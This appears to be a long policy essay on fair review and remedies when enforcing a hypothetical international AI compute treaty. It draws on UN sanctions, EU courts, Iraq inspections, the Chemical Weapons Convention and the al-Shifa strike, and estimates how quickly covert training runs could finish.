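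The rule also covers companies. In 2009 the British Treasury cut off Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from London's financial markets, alleging that it had financed firms in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the bank must receive enough information to refute the case against it as far as possible. In 2013 the Supreme Court held its first secret hearing, at the Treasury's insistence, and said afterwards that the secret material had made no difference to its reasoning. A majority quashed the Treasury's order.

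But the rule doesn't apply to every kind of case. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to tell an immigration officer even the outline of why he had lost his security clearance, since he faced neither detention nor a curfew. A treaty body could argue that a short suspension of computer access is closer to his case than to detention or a curfew, but it could hardly argue the same about destroying a data centre.

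### The EU's closed procedure

Article 105 of the EU's *Rules of Procedure of the General Court* (2015) introduced a detailed procedure for secret evidence. Either side may submit material that affects the security or international relations of the EU or its member states, and explain why the other side should not see it.

The judges then decide whether the secrecy is justified and whether the other side should receive a summary, much as the Court of Justice required in 2013. In exceptional cases they can rely on material the other side has not seen at all, if it is essential to the decision.

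This procedure has no special advocates, so the judges have to find the weak points in the secret evidence themselves. *Closed evidence in EU courts*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the procedure violates the European Convention on Human Rights when the applicant does not receive even the essence of the evidence.

The procedure could not start until both EU courts had adopted rules for guarding the documents, which they did in September 2016. No published judgment is known to rest on evidence submitted under it. One likely reason is that the Council of the EU now supports most of its sanctions with press reports and other public sources. Governments may also be more willing to have a listing annulled than to send secret evidence to a court in Luxembourg.

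### The Ombudsperson's access to classified files

The UN Ombudsperson sees classified material only if a government agrees to share it. The office therefore negotiates arrangements with governments that set out in advance how it may use their secrets and what its report may reveal. Malanjum preferred to sign these before a case began, because deadlines leave little time to negotiate during one. The office had 22 arrangements and one ad hoc arrangement in September 2024. Malanjum reported the same numbers in March 2025, after sending a model agreement to several more states, including three in South-East Asia.

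The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information* lists 21 of the states, most of them European. The United States, which had proposed many of the names on the sanctions list, joined only in November 2015, more than five years after the office opened. Russia and China are not among the 21, and neither is any state in Africa, South Asia or East Asia. The ad hoc arrangement was made in 2016 with a Syrian government that has since fallen.

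An arrangement does not oblige a government to share information. Between late March and late September 2024, the office received 17 submissions containing information, some from the same state. Four states replied that they had nothing to share, and five gave an opinion on whether the person should stay on the list. Over the next six months, three cases ended and only one state failed to reply in them, compared with seven states in two earlier cases. Some governments will discuss sensitive matters only face to face, so the UN's lack of travel money also limits what the Ombudsperson can learn.

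In one of those cases, the Security Council itself had named the person in a resolution, so there was no proposing state to ask for the original evidence.

The Ombudsperson must respect whatever confidentiality rules the supplying state sets, and so may know something decisive that the petitioner never hears. At least an independent person has read the file, which did not happen for Mr Kadi in 2001. But the Ombudsperson must both question the evidence and reach a conclusion about it, and nobody in the secret part of the procedure is assigned to argue for the petitioner.

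### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, independent inspectors could check some of the intelligence that governments used to justify it. In September 2002, the British government claimed in a dossier that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In October, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although State Department analysts disputed the nuclear claim. On 5 February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the case to the Security Council and said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons.

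Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. Hans Blix led the UN team for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei's International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with nuclear weapons. Blix's team carried out more than 700 inspections before it left in March 2003. It found some empty chemical warheads and made Iraq start destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Blix later said that intelligence tips had led to finds at only three sites, none involving weapons of mass destruction.

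The inspectors' individual checks are more instructive than the totals. Powell had shown satellite images of a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was clearing it out before an inspection. Blix told the Council that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could have been routine. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. One letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. His agency could discover this without knowing who had supplied the documents, but it needed the documents themselves, which the United States handed over months after governments had first used the claim.

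The story of the mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence would not let the CIA question him directly before the war. Days after Powell's speech, inspectors visited the site near Baghdad where he said the trucks went in and out, and found a wall blocking the route he had described. In 2011 he admitted he had made the story up.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons for more than a year. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, though Saddam Hussein hoped to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. American troops also found thousands of chemical shells left over from before 1991.

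The inspectors were not certain before the war either. Blix complained in January 2003 that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament, and he could not account for anthrax that Iraq claimed to have destroyed. The Survey Group later found that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about weapons he did not have, partly to deter Iran. Inspections can also miss weapons programmes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering a large secret programme elsewhere.

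The inspectors also did not see all the intelligence. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not told them about 21 of the 105 sites it considered most suspicious. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring a government to give inspectors its evidence before using it to justify a disabling measure, except in an emergency.

### Evidence of a covert AI project

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so their supply is easier to watch, and developers may be able to avoid detection by spreading a training run across many ordinary-looking buildings.

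*Chip records* include sales, serial numbers and shipping documents. An enforcement body could usually show them to the accused, who may hold copies. The records can prove that a company bought chips, but not what it did with them, and a company that resold its chips honestly might be the last owner on record. Future chips could report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. But if someone extracted a chip's secret key, they could fake its location, so the accused would need an expert who could examine the chip.

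*Power use* is easy to disclose, since the owner receives the electricity bill, but inspectors can learn little from it about what the computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify a training run from power readings if a capable state was trying to disguise it, unless the inspectors had temporary access to the code.

An enforcement body can show the accused commercial satellite images, but a government may refuse to release its own because they reveal how much detail its satellites can capture and when they pass overhead. The government could instead release a blurred version or buy a commercial image of the same place. The accused also needs to know when the images were taken, as Blix's answer to Powell shows.

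Whistleblower testimony is the hardest evidence to share. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective against many kinds of violation, including those that leave little physical trace. But the more an informer knows, the more easily the company can identify them. Someone independent should at least question the informer in person, which American intelligence failed to do properly with Curveball.

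An enforcement body can share inspection results more freely than other evidence, because the accused was present at the inspection. The secrets that need protecting are the accused's own, such as model weights and customers' data. To protect them, inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, or use hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. Most of these techniques still need years of development.

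The accused could also use its own records to show that it did not have enough spare computing power for a banned training run. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 30 days they provide 720,000 chip-hours. A training run that reached the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 278,000 chip-hours at full speed. If inspectors can confirm what the company did with more than about 442,000 chip-hours, too few remain for a banned run on those chips that month. The company could not prove in the same way that it had no undeclared chips.

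### An unexplained power load

Suppose a treaty body learns that, since March, a metalworks in Kazakhstan has been drawing 28 megawatts more than its furnaces need. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the extra power could run 20,000 of them. At full speed, these chips could pass the MIRI draft's limit in about 14 hours, or in less than two days at a third of that speed.

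The load could also come from a new furnace at the plant or from bitcoin mining, which Kazakhstan's cheap electricity has encouraged. Mining machines also run day and night and need cooling, but their chips perform one fixed calculation and can't train an AI model.

Suppose the body also has a commercial satellite image showing new cooling units on the roof, a distributor's records showing that 18,000 AI chips went missing in February, and an intercepted message in which a manager mentions "the training hall". The body could show the owner the meter readings, the image and the serial numbers of the missing chips, but disclosing the message might reveal whose phone it came from.

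If the body told the owner only about the electricity and cooling, the owner would be in the same position as the detainee who saw his bank records but not the alleged link to terrorism. A fair summary would include the body's belief that the site houses about 18,000 AI chips from that distributor and has used them to train a model since March. The owner could then produce invoices for the mining machines and records of the bitcoin they earned, or invite inspectors to the site. A special advocate could challenge the message, perhaps by pointing out that a metalworks also trains apprentices.

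Refusing to let anyone in would be suspicious, but the owner might be mining bitcoin illegally and avoiding electricity charges, rather than hiding a covert AI project. The body could offer an inspection limited to identifying the chips and promise not to pass on evidence of other offences. Refusing that offer would be much stronger evidence against the owner.

Dividing the same 20,000 chips among 40 sites would reduce the extra load at each to 0.7 megawatts, which a small factory could use without attracting attention. The MIRI draft's monitoring rules begin at 16 chips, which would use about as much power as three electric cars charging at home. Meter readings could not support an accusation about clusters this small, so the case would depend on chip records, which the accused can see, or on an informer they cannot question.

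## Whether review can finish before a suspected project does harm

The owner of the metalworks in Kazakhstan would need several days to collect invoices for mining machines or arrange a visit by inspectors. If the building holds 20,000 AI chips, they could finish a banned training run in about a day and a half. An enforcement body may act too late if it waits for the owner's answer, but it may shut down an innocent business if it doesn't.

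### Acting first and reviewing soon afterwards

Courts usually handle this conflict by issuing a temporary order and reviewing it quickly. In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension, and the person bound by it can ask for a hearing on two days' notice.

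A 2010 British law on terrorist assets, since replaced, also raised the standard of proof over time. The Treasury could freeze a person's money for 30 days if it reasonably suspected that the person was involved in terrorism, but to keep the money frozen after that, it needed a reasonable belief that they were.

This approach works only if the authority can undo the measure and review comes soon. The freeze on Mr Kadi's assets could be undone, but review was not prompt, since the freeze lasted almost eleven years.

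### Measures that can be undone and measures that cannot

A bank can lift a freeze in minutes because the money never left the account. Switching off a data centre is nearly as easy to reverse. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a company that gets its power back can resume from the last copy, although it loses the time and perhaps some customers. An enforcement body can also return seized chips, but they lose value quickly as faster ones come out, so a company that waits two years gets back outdated equipment.

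Nobody can undo the destruction of a building or the deaths of people inside it, which is why critics still cite the 1998 American strike on the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. Hardware can be bought again, but new chips may take months to arrive.

Secrecy also cannot be restored after a leak. A trained model is a file, and once a copy has left the building, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. An inspection could therefore harm a company permanently if an inspector copied its model, even if nothing was damaged. Cutting the company's power looks more drastic but may do less lasting damage.

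Some safeguards against cheating would also be irreversible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure enclosure that destroys the chip inside if it detects tampering. A careless technician could set it off without any official having decided to destroy the chip.

But delay can also cause permanent harm. After a banned run ends, the operator can copy the finished model and hide it, and cutting the power would not recover the copies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B takes up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about five times the computation at which their ban begins.

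### How fast a banned run could finish

The time a project needs to reach a computing limit depends mainly on how many chips it has. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so it is reasonable to assume 40 per cent of the peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, reaching the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours.

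| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Approximate power needed | State of the run after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts | 17 per cent complete |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 14 megawatts | finished two days earlier |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 megawatts | finished more than four days earlier |

The MIRI draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself. Mr Chekkouri's delisting request to the UN Ombudsperson took fourteen months. In that time, 1,000 chips could complete fourteen training runs of about a month each, one after another.

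The fastest runs are also the hardest to hide. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city. A site with 1,000 chips could go unnoticed in a factory, but using so few would give reviewers up to four weeks. Operators might avoid this trade-off by dividing a run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that clusters of around 5,000 chips could train a large model together. Twenty such clusters would have as many chips as the largest site in the table, although slow connections between them would lengthen the run.

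A large declared data centre could also break the rules overnight. The enforcement body would already know the address and probably have inspectors there, so it could cut the power first and hear the owner's case the next day.

Crossing the limit would breach the treaty but would not in itself be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, both exceeded the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which the largest developers had surpassed by 2025, would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months. So at present, a review lasting a few days would seldom decide whether a disaster happens, even if the banned run finished in the meantime.

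The time available for review will shrink as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient, 1,000 chips could produce in ten days a model that now takes them 29, and faster chips would shorten the time further. Treaty members would therefore have to revise the review deadlines along with the limits on computation.

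People who believe that a single training run could produce an AI beyond human control will consider even a few days too long to wait for a review. Their argument supports cutting the site's power at once, but it does not by itself justify destroying the site before anyone has checked the evidence, unless the power cannot be cut.

### The timetable for a challenge inspection

A similar problem arises under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a government can clean up a laboratory while diplomats argue. The convention therefore sets many of its deadlines in hours. Its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a paper in the Michigan Journal of International Law, describes the convention's procedures as progressively stronger steps. A government should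 normally begin by asking the other government for an explanation, but it can go straight to demanding an inspection.

The request must name the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It goes at the same time to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council can go on discussing the case, but this may not delay the inspectors.

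The remaining deadlines are in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The following limits run from their arrival in the country:

- Within 12 hours, the government must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Within 24 hours, it must accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose another.
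- Within 36 hours, it must bring the team to the boundary, even if the two sides still disagree about where it runs.
- Within 108 hours, it must let the team inside.

The government can take five days, including the minimum notice, to let inspectors in. The inspection may last 84 hours. The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection's end. The Council then considers whether the accused government broke the treaty and whether the accusing government abused the procedure, and both governments may take part.

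Five days would be too slow for an AI treaty, since 10,000 chips could finish a banned training run before the inspectors got inside. The exit checks would not help much either. Inspectors may examine vehicles leaving the site, except private passenger cars, but may not search people. Those limits make sense when inspectors are looking for artillery shells, but they would let someone carry out a memory stick. The MIRI draft would allow searches of people and set a 24-hour deadline, which would fix both problems unless the United States or China vetoed the inspection.

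The Convention also lets the accused government protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. A government that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way, and the team must begin with the least intrusive methods that will work. An AI treaty could keep those two rules, but it would need a different list of things the owner may hide, because inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers.

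### Why no government has asked for one

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, including during the disputes of 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 Russia asked the OPCW, under a different article, for technical help with alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. A year later, its representative complained that Germany and other countries had not answered Russian requests for clarification. In November 2026 Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine and for Sudan to investigate allegations on its own territory, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

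Governments have often had milder options that worked. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the OPCW resolved a range of compliance failures through informal clarification, technical visits and agreed deadlines. These methods worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria.

Demanding an inspection is also a public accusation. Inspectors who find nothing embarrass the accuser, even if the target removed the evidence the night before. The request may expose an intelligence source. In 2003 the United States accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme but did not ask for an inspection.

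Malaysia was similarly cautious after assassins killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. It asked the OPCW for technical help but kept the investigation mostly to itself. In *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition*, Serbin (2025) infers that governments, including Malaysia's, considered a more aggressive response too escalatory or counterproductive. Malaysia could not have demanded an inspection in North Korea, which has never joined the Convention, but it could have invited a full OPCW investigation at home.

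A successful inspection might also lead to no action. Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the Executive Council, but acting on the findings takes two thirds, so Russia and its supporters need only a little over a third of the members to prevent a decision. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* notes that the OPCW's governing bodies were still polarised in 2025.

Syria was the clearest opportunity to use a challenge inspection. On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, a research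 centre in the Barzah district of Damascus, in November 2017 and had seen no banned activity. In theory, a request made the day after the attack could have put inspectors inside all three sites before the strikes.

In practice, Syria might have obstructed inspectors. Those sent to Douma could not enter until 21 April. Russia blamed the air strikes for the delay. TRT World's *US says Russia 'may have tampered' with attack site in Syria* quotes a diplomatic source who said that evidence might have disappeared in the meantime. OPCW investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost five years after the strikes.

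Unused inspection powers may still deter, since a government planning a secret stockpile cannot be sure that nobody will demand an inspection. But an AI treaty that relied on accusations by governments could have the same trouble getting inspections started. Its technical staff could instead order them automatically, for example whenever a certain number of chips went missing. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections at chemical plants, and governments accept them partly because they involve no accusation.

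### Matching the review to the measure

The Chemical Weapons Convention also ranks its penalties by severity. The Executive Council can ask a government to correct a breach by a deadline. If the government fails, the wider membership can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures such as economic restrictions, or take a grave case to the UN. The drafters left the use of force to the Security Council. Only Syria has lost rights this way. OPCW investigators concluded that its air force dropped chemical weapons on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and the members suspended its vote in April 2021.

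An AI treaty could attach a stronger form of review to each more severe measure:

*Monitoring*, such as extra electricity meters or a visit by inspectors, would need written reasons from the head of the technical staff. The owner could object afterwards. Because of the risk of leaks, a reviewer would quickly decide what the inspectors may copy.

*Power-off* would need an independent judge's approval, beforehand if possible and otherwise within a day. The order would lapse after a week unless a panel heard the owner and renewed it.

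A panel would have to approve any seizure in advance, with a special advocate to test any secret evidence. Inspectors could seal the chips in place to prevent the owner from moving them before the hearing. The enforcement body would have to keep seized chips in working order until the case ended.

Destruction would require the full panel to rule, after the accused had a chance to answer, that no lesser measure would stop the project in time.

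This arrangement puts the most effort into preventing irreversible mistakes. It also gives officials a reason to choose milder measures, which they can get approved sooner.

Review would not have to be slowest in the most urgent cases. Suppose a hostile government refuses entry to a site with 10,000 chips, the run will end in three days, and nobody can cut the power or seize anything without force. The panel would only have to decide whether there was strong evidence of a banned run, including the refusal itself, and whether anything short of an attack could stop it. A panel that had followed the case since the chips went missing could probably do that within a day.

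The name of a measure can also be a poor guide to its severity. Switching off a cloud provider that serves hospitals may do more harm than seizing a few hundred idle chips. The judge would therefore have to consider the likely effects on everyone who depends on the site, which takes longer than checking the measure's category. Officials could also make a mild measure severe by renewing a week-long shutdown until the company went bankrupt.

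A powerful state could still attack after the panel refused, but would find it harder to claim that it had acted under the treaty.

### A judge on call

International judges can work quickly. At the Olympic Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport has arbitrators on site who normally decide disputes within 24 hours. Their cases involve eligibility and doping rather than intelligence reports, but they are also urgent, because the athlete's event is often the next day.

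The International Court of Justice has acted as quickly at least once. On the evening of 2 March 1999, Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The next day the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution, but Arizona executed him that evening. The court ruled in 2001 that such orders are binding. A judge on call can therefore answer in time, but that helps only if the people with the power to act wait for the answer and obey it.

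British surveillance law deals with that risk by setting a deadline for the review of urgent orders. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant alone, but an independent judicial commissioner must review it by the end of the third working day. If the commissioner refuses approval, the warrant ends. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to orders to cut off electricity. Inspectors would have to restore the power unless a judge had approved the order by the deadline, so delay would no longer favour the accuser.

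### When emergencies become routine

Temporary powers tend to last. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency that let officials order house searches and house arrests without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks it used these powers to confine about two dozen environmental activists to their homes during the Paris climate summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and before it ended in November 2017, a new law made versions of several of the powers permanent.

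Review by on-call judges can also become routine. The secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics call it a rubber stamp because it usually hears only the government. In 2013 the court told Congress that its questions had led to substantial changes in about a quarter of the applications over three months, so the low number of refusals understates its influence. But the published figures did not show this, and the people under surveillance had no one to argue for them.

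A judge who hears only the accuser in an emergency will probably approve most requests, because a wrong refusal could be disastrous, while a wrong approval cuts off the target's electricity for a week. The later hearing therefore matters more than the first approval. A different judge should conduct it, so that nobody has to admit a mistake, and the enforcement body should need stronger evidence each time it asks for a renewal. The rules could also bar it from obtaining a second emergency order on the same evidence, although an intelligence service that wants another week can usually find something new to add.

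## What is owed when enforcement hits the wrong target

When a judge refuses to renew a shutdown order, a data centre's owner gets the electricity back but may still have lost customers who left during the week it was off. People harmed by mistaken sanctions, missile strikes and peacekeeping operations have sought compensation for such losses from courts and governments, and most have received very little.

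### Five kinds of remedy

An institution can put a mistake right in several ways, and it may grant one of them while refusing the rest.

*Ending the measure* stops the harm from continuing. *A public finding of error* shows banks, customers and neighbours that the accusation was unfounded. *Restoration* returns what the authority took, such as money, chips or premises. *Compensation* pays for what cannot be returned. *A penalty for a reckless accuser* does little for the victim directly, but gives future accusers a reason to check the facts.

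People the UN has delisted have reliably received only an end to the sanctions and the return of their frozen money. The UN does not admit mistakes in individual listings or compensate people for them, and no state is known to have been penalized for proposing the wrong name.

A few people obtained more elsewhere. For example, Mr Kadi won annulments, Mr Sayadi and Ms Vinck obtained a non-binding call for Belgium to compensate them, and Mr Nada received legal costs.

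### Damages in the EU courts

The EU must pay for damage that its institutions cause unlawfully. A claimant has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, a real loss, and a causal link between the two.

Jose Maria Sison, the exiled founder of the Communist Party of the Philippines, won the annulment of his listing on the EU's separate terrorist list. He then asked the EU General Court (2011) for about 291,000 euros in damages, plus about 200 euros for every month until judgment. The court dismissed the claim because the breach was not serious enough. The rules were hard to interpret, which in its view made the mistake excusable.

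Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that works on power projects, was the first to win damages in an EU court over sanctions. The EU listed it in May 2011 for allegedly supplying equipment to Iran's nuclear site at Fordow, but the Council of the EU could not support the allegation in court. The General Court annulled the listing in November 2014. According to European Sanctions' *EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case* (2014), the company claimed 7.66 million euros plus interest, including 2 million for damage to its reputation. The court awarded 50,000 euros, less than one per cent of the claim.

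Most of the claim was for lost contracts and suppliers. That part failed because the company's documents did not prove that the listing had caused the losses or how large they were. Such proof is hard to produce because a European supplier that drops an Iranian customer seldom explains why, and wider sanctions were driving trade away from Iran at the same time.

The court awarded the 50,000 euros for damage to the company's reputation. It took into account that the accusation was serious and unsupported by evidence, and that the Council had maintained it despite the company's protests. But as European Sanctions notes, the court did not explain how it reached the figure, except to say that it had judged what was fair.

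Both sides appealed. The company wanted more, and the Council argued that it should pay nothing. The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals on 30 May 2017, the London law firm Gherson reports. The Court held that the Council's duty to have evidence for its reasons was clear by 2011, so ignoring it was a sufficiently serious breach. It also found no error in the amount awarded.

Although the Council had made the same mistake in many other sanctions cases, only a few payments followed the ruling, and they were small. In 2019 the General Court awarded 71,000 euros to Fereydoun Mahmoudian, an Iranian businessman who had spent more than three years on the list along with his company, Fulmen. Tehran Bureau's *Fulmen v Council of the European Union* reports that the court did not consider annulment alone enough to repair the harm.

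In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union began allowing claims for damage caused by the EU's foreign-policy decisions, not just by the regulations that carry them out. Carrozzini and Lonardo (2021), in *Non-Contractual Liability For EU Sanctions*, see this as a step towards treating foreign policy like other areas of EU law. But the claimant, the Iranian bank Refah Kargaran, still lost. The courts had annulled its sanctions listing because the Council's reasons were inadequate, and inadequate reasons do not in themselves make the EU liable. An authority may therefore have to pay for publishing a specific accusation without evidence, but can avoid paying for a vague one unless the victim also proves that it was unfounded.

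### The bombing of the al-Shifa factory

On 7 August 1998 Al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the US Navy fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The strike destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman. President Bill Clinton said that the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and was making an ingredient for nerve gas.

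The main evidence was a soil sample taken near the factory. The CIA reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. There were also intelligence reports that bin Laden had helped finance the factory.

The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* recounts that some officials had doubts before the strike. Mary McCarthy, who handled intelligence programmes on the National Security Council staff, warned that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. She called the link to bin Laden rather uncertain. Senior State Department officials thought they had independently confirmed the conclusions of the White House counter-terrorism staff, but both groups were probably relying on the same report. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, considered what would happen if the president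 spared the factory and somebody released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

Sudan denied the accusation, let journalists walk through the ruins and asked the UN Security Council for a fact-finding mission, which the Council never sent. Salah Idris, a Saudi banker born in Sudan, had bought the factory for 18 million dollars only five months before the strike. By his account, it had made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan, and American officials did not know he owned it until after they had destroyed it.

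European laboratories tested samples from the site for Idris and found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into, according to *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999). They also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2 per cent of it after five days. The CIA reportedly analysed its own sample a month after collecting it, so its detection of EMPTA is hard to explain unless the soil had contained a great deal of the chemical or the collectors had preserved the sample carefully. The breakdown product probably lasts for years, so its absence also counts against the accusation. Idris paid for these tests, but the United States released no details of its own analysis that an outside chemist could check.

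The US Treasury froze Idris's assets after the strike and released them in May 1999, after he sued. It neither apologised nor explained its decision, though Democracy Now!'s *US Admits Error in Bombing of Sudanese Pharmaceutical Plant* treats the release as an admission of error. Clinton, Berger and George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later told the 9/11 Commission that they had been right, and pointed to the soil sample. The Commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

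### Why the American courts dismissed the claims

In July 2000 Idris and his company sued the United States for $50 million under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The trial court dismissed the case in 2003, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2004).

Idris accepted that the government does not have to pay for enemy property it destroys in war, but he argued that the factory had never been enemy property. The appeal court ruled that the Constitution gives the president the power to decide which foreign-owned property abroad belongs to the enemy, and that judges cannot supervise that decision. It therefore never considered whether the intelligence was wrong.

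The judges relied partly on an 1868 case about Greytown, Nicaragua, which an American warship destroyed in 1854. A French family's merchandise burned with the town, and the court held that people who keep property in a foreign place must accept the risks of being there. A court could give the same answer to a hospital that rents computing power in a foreign data centre.

Older cases also distinguish property the army destroys from property it takes for its own use. Owners of steamboats that carried Union troops in the Civil War received payment, but owners of bridges the army burned did not. If judges applied this distinction to AI chips, a government might have to pay for chips it seized and used, but not for chips it blew up.

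Idris had brought a separate case in 2001, after the CIA refused to compensate him or retract its allegations. By the time the full D.C. Circuit decided *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2010), he had dropped his claim for money. He wanted the court to declare that the failure to compensate him violated international law and that officials had defamed him, and to order a retraction. All nine judges ruled against him. Five held that they could not decide whether the attack was "mistaken and not justified" without second-guessing the president's decision to use force. They rejected the defamation claim for the same reason, because the statements about Idris repeated the justification for the strike, but said they were not implying that the attack had been justified. The other four thought his claims were legally too weak for a federal court to hear.

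The court distinguished a missile strike from the seizure of property under a statute, after which the Constitution appears to require a hearing. An owner may therefore get a hearing before a judge if soldiers seize the property, but not if they bomb it.

Congress could have paid Idris without a court ruling, but a compensation bill introduced in 2001 died in committee. Washington has paid for other mistakes. In May 1999, nine months after the al-Shifa strike, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had misidentified as a Yugoslav military office. The United States apologised and paid China 28 million dollars for the building and 4.5 million for the dead and injured. China had a veto in the Security Council and was in trade talks with Washington, while Sudan was on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism.

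Under the 2020 settlement of claims between the United States and Sudan, Sudan paid 335 million dollars, mainly for victims of the embassy bombings and of the attack on the warship *USS Cole*, though it denied involvement in the attacks. *The United States Settles Claims Against Sudan* (Bettauer 2023) points out that the agreement was not reciprocal, unlike the one with Libya that partly served as its model. The settlement therefore included no American payment for the factory.

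### The immunity of international organisations

If an international body rather than a state makes the mistake, the organisation's immunity can prevent the victim from suing. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. The immunity is meant to stop any one country's judges from controlling an organisation that works for all its members. But the same convention requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, including claims for injury.

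In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" that Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect. An association of relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands in The Hague. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' complaint in 2013, reasoning that lawsuits in national courts could interfere with the Security Council's work. The European Court did not accept that the UN loses its immunity whenever victims have no other remedy.

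The relatives could still sue the Netherlands, because courts can attribute peacekeepers' conduct to the state that sent them. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10 per cent of the losses of the families of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had forced to leave their compound. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if they had been allowed to stay.

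The cholera victims in Haiti had no such alternative. In October 2010 sewage from a camp of Nepalese peacekeepers polluted a river and started an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN had agreed with Haiti to set up a claims commission, but never did. About 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. In 2013 it refused to consider them because, it said, this would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

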